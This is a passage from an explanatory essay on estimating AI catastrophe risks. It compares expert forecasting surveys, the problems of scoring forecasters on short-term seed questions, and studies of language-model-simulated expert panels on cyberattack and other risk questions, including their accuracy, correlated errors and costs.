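| LEAP | The same | 2030 | 0.08% if AI advances slowly, 1% if rapidly |
| LEAP | The same | 2100 | 2% if slowly, 10% if rapidly |
| LEAP | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| MIT Delphi | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion or more in losses, or a comparable harm to rights or institutions | Late 2030 | Up to 21.5% for a single risk |

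A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the MIT threshold for deaths is roughly 800 times lower than the one in the tournament. The MIT study also gives averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the others give medians.

LEAP's smaller event is more comparable to the MIT panel's risks because it has the same $100 billion threshold. Experts put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 62%, and thought that if it did, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. That is lower than the MIT panel's estimates for three individual risks, even though 50 deaths are also enough for LEAP's event to count.

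Harms to rights and institutions, which LEAP's question doesn't include, could explain part of this. The use of averages could explain another part, and anyone could check this by calculating medians from the public MIT data. The MIT panel may also have been more worried. But a 10% chance of a $100 billion loss by 2030 is consistent with a 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by then, and it would be a mistake to quote either as "the risk of AI catastrophe".

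### Can short-term AI questions serve as seed questions?

Volcanologists weight experts by their scores on seed questions, and questions about AI in the next year or two could serve the same purpose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, since nobody can build a track record of forecasting artificial general intelligence directly.

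Organisers could ask experts questions that are much closer to the real hazard than a mathematics benchmark. A panel on ransomware could predict cybercrime losses. In LEAP's survey, the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI advances slowly, or $31 billion if it advances rapidly. A panel on biological risks could predict the results of experiments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. They also said in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk.

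Little evidence so far suggests that skill at short-term forecasting carries over to forecasting catastrophes. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving accurate forecasters more weight would therefore probably have changed the group's estimates very little. They may still be better at judging extinction risk, but we can't tell from these correlations because nobody knows the right answer.

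Weighting by the AI questions alone might have changed the estimates more. Experts did better on these four questions and were more worried about AI, so the weighting would have favoured the higher estimates. But the questions all concerned benchmark results from a few years of rapid progress, and anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all of them. Four such results therefore provide little more evidence than one would. The Classical Model's calibration score treats seed questions as independent, so it would greatly overstate the strength of this evidence.

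Short track records can also reward forecasters for ignoring rare disasters. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of a pandemic with a 2% chance each year. After 49 years without one, a forecaster who always said 0% has a perfect Brier score, while one who correctly said 2% has a slightly worse one. If the pandemic comes in year 50, the squared errors add up to 1.00 for the first forecaster and 0.98 for the second, so the correct forecaster scores better only after the disaster, and only slightly.

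Forecasters with good track records can disagree about AI, so the estimate can depend on which of them an organiser picks. Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group that includes Sempere, expects AI to transform the world sooner than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

Seed questions also need answers that don't depend on opinion. LEAP has asked when most of its own panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, which measures their expectations of each other as well as of AI. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first LEAP report because of an error involving a question of this general type.

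A better approach may be to start from the catastrophe and work back. In a project called conditional trees, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them experts, to find short-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk. Questions chosen this way are more relevant to people's beliefs about risk, but they don't necessarily test how well those people judge catastrophes.

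### A panel made of language models

If human experts are slow and disagree, organisers might ask AI models instead. Models are now good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which uses questions from prediction markets and public data. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the comparison relies on extrapolating from human forecasts made in 2024. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, but by a margin so small that it could easily be chance.

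Risk panels, however, often ask how likely something would be under certain conditions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested a method designed for risk estimates. It works like this:

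1. The organisers write a question and a briefing, and give a language model five personas, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer.
2. Each persona separately gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. Another copy of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the figures and the main arguments without naming anyone.
4. The personas revise their estimates, and the organisers take the mean or median.

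Nobody knows the true answers to most risk questions, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested simulated panels on something they could check. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. These are the results for panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1:

| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rates | Average error (percentage points) | Error from guessing the other agents' average |
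|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

The panels used the information they had. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. Hiding a strong agent lowers the average score of the rest, so a guess based on that average is too low when the true score is high. Most of the improvement came from learning the agents' names, which let the models reason about how capable each agent was.

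This is a good result, but the task is much easier than estimating the damage from ransomware. The panel could see how 19 similar agents had done on the same benchmark, but there is no comparable set of cases showing what happens when criminals do or don't get a new model. The test also used only one round of answers, so we can't tell from it whether the feedback helps. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

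Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies with models. In SaferAI's malware workshop, the estimates of two human groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points, and Claude's by 12.8. The models' answers were therefore believable, but their agreement with Group A isn't evidence of accuracy, because Group B had an equally sensible argument.

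In the third study, 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. Under strong warming, their median for 2050 was 120 mm, while both simulated panels gave about 65 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The study was published before the models' training ended, so its results may have been in their training data, which makes the disagreement more striking.

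Results in economics are also mixed. *Prompting for Policy* compares simulated and human experts' forecasts of European inflation, growth and unemployment. The simulated experts weren't consistently more accurate, and the human forecasts of long-term inflation were closer almost every time.

### Human and simulated estimates of ransomware

SaferAI's study of AI-enabled cyberattacks is a more practical test, because Murray and colleagues relied on simulated experts for every type of attack except ransomware. For ransomware, they had human answers to compare with the simulated ones.

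The human and simulated panels gave similar probabilities, such as the chance of completing a step in an attack, but disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts often expected AI to increase these quantities much less than the human experts did, so their estimate of the total risk was lower. This gap grew as the imagined AI became more capable. The simulated experts were also less uncertain, especially about the most capable AI.

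A lower estimate isn't necessarily worse, since the human experts disagreed widely about the same quantities. But if the simulated experts are also too cautious about quantities in the other eight types of attack, the real increases in risk are larger than the study's models implied. The models already implied that AI available at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine types. One human expert reviewed all the simulated experts' estimates for implausible values, but that wouldn't necessarily catch estimates that were plausible but consistently somewhat low.

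Lorenz and Fritz ran their own simulated panels on the same ransomware questions. One question was about the amount paid by victims who pay a ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do lose $550,000. In each panel, four of the five personas mistakenly multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

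The written reasoning made the problem easy to trace, and rerunning the question took little effort, which is an advantage over a human panel that has already disbanded. But the researchers looked for the mistake because the human answers were different. If they had used only the simulated panel, they would have seen four out of five experts agree.

### Are five personas five experts?

Averaging works because different people make different mistakes. If everyone makes the same mistake, adding more people doesn't help. Suppose the errors of any two panellists have a correlation of *ρ*, and all *n* panellists are equally accurate. Their average is then as reliable as the average of this many independent experts:

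*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five panellists are worth about 2.3 independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.3, and about 1.2 if it is 0.8. At 0.8, even a hundred are worth only about 1.25.

Nobody has measured this correlation for simulated risk panels, but the personas seem to add little variety. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, while the gap between models fell only to 4.4. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" in the malware study, the panels' average estimates changed by only two or three points.

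When simulated experts agree after feedback, their agreement mostly reflects the fact that one model produced all their answers. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat first-round disagreement and differences between models as better signs of uncertainty than the spread of final estimates. Using several companies' models helps, but those models were trained on many of the same documents, and some come from the companies whose products the panel is assessing.

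Adding more bots can make a forecast worse. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, while the team of the ten best scored 0.26 below. Human experts aren't independent either, as the malware workshop showed, but organisers can at least invite people with different jobs and experience.

### Can simulated experts raise new hazards?

In the tests by Lorenz and Fritz and by SaferAI, people had already chosen the quantities, so the results do not show whether a simulated panel would notice a hazard that the organisers had missed.

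Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave one model more freedom. They had it play five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They let the simulated experts choose which factors mattered, and instructed them to argue and not to agree too quickly. The simulated experts settled on 15 factors, each with three possible states, and judged how the factors affect one another. The full transcripts run to more than 250,000 words.

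This shows that a simulated panel can choose its own subjects. But the model started from a catalogue of factors, which it was free to go beyond, and the instructions required the simulated experts to agree on one outcome for each item. Ross and Ross present the work as a proof of concept. Testing whether the panel found anything new would require comparing its factors with the catalogue and with a list from human experts who had seen neither.

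For AI risks, researchers could take a model whose training ended before a particular hazard became known and see whether it lists that hazard in response to an open-ended question. They would also need to count its false alarms, since a list of 5,000 hazards will include some real ones by chance. Models are trained on far more text than any panellist has read, so they might be very good at recognising that a problem from aviation could also occur in AI, but they are less likely to identify something a fraud investigator noticed last week and hasn't written down.

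### What a human panel costs

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour, according to Lorenz and Fritz. Several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years for a major 1990 study of accident risks at five American nuclear plants. Hiring a team of superforecasters is quicker, but Alexander estimates that it still takes several weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

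Long discussions are particularly expensive. If everyone in the eight-week study of AI risk had worked their group's median hours, the total would have been about 1,200 hours. At $300 an hour, that would cost roughly $366,000, excluding the organisers' time.

For frontier AI, the delay in surveying experts may matter more than the cost. When LEAP's survey on METR's measure opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could handle tasks of about an hour and a half. By 8 May, that figure had doubled. Researchers can rerun a simulated panel the same day, but they need to give it up-to-date briefings because a model's training data also goes out of date. The training data for GPT-5.1, one of the models Lorenz and Fritz used for their 2026 paper, ended in September 2024.
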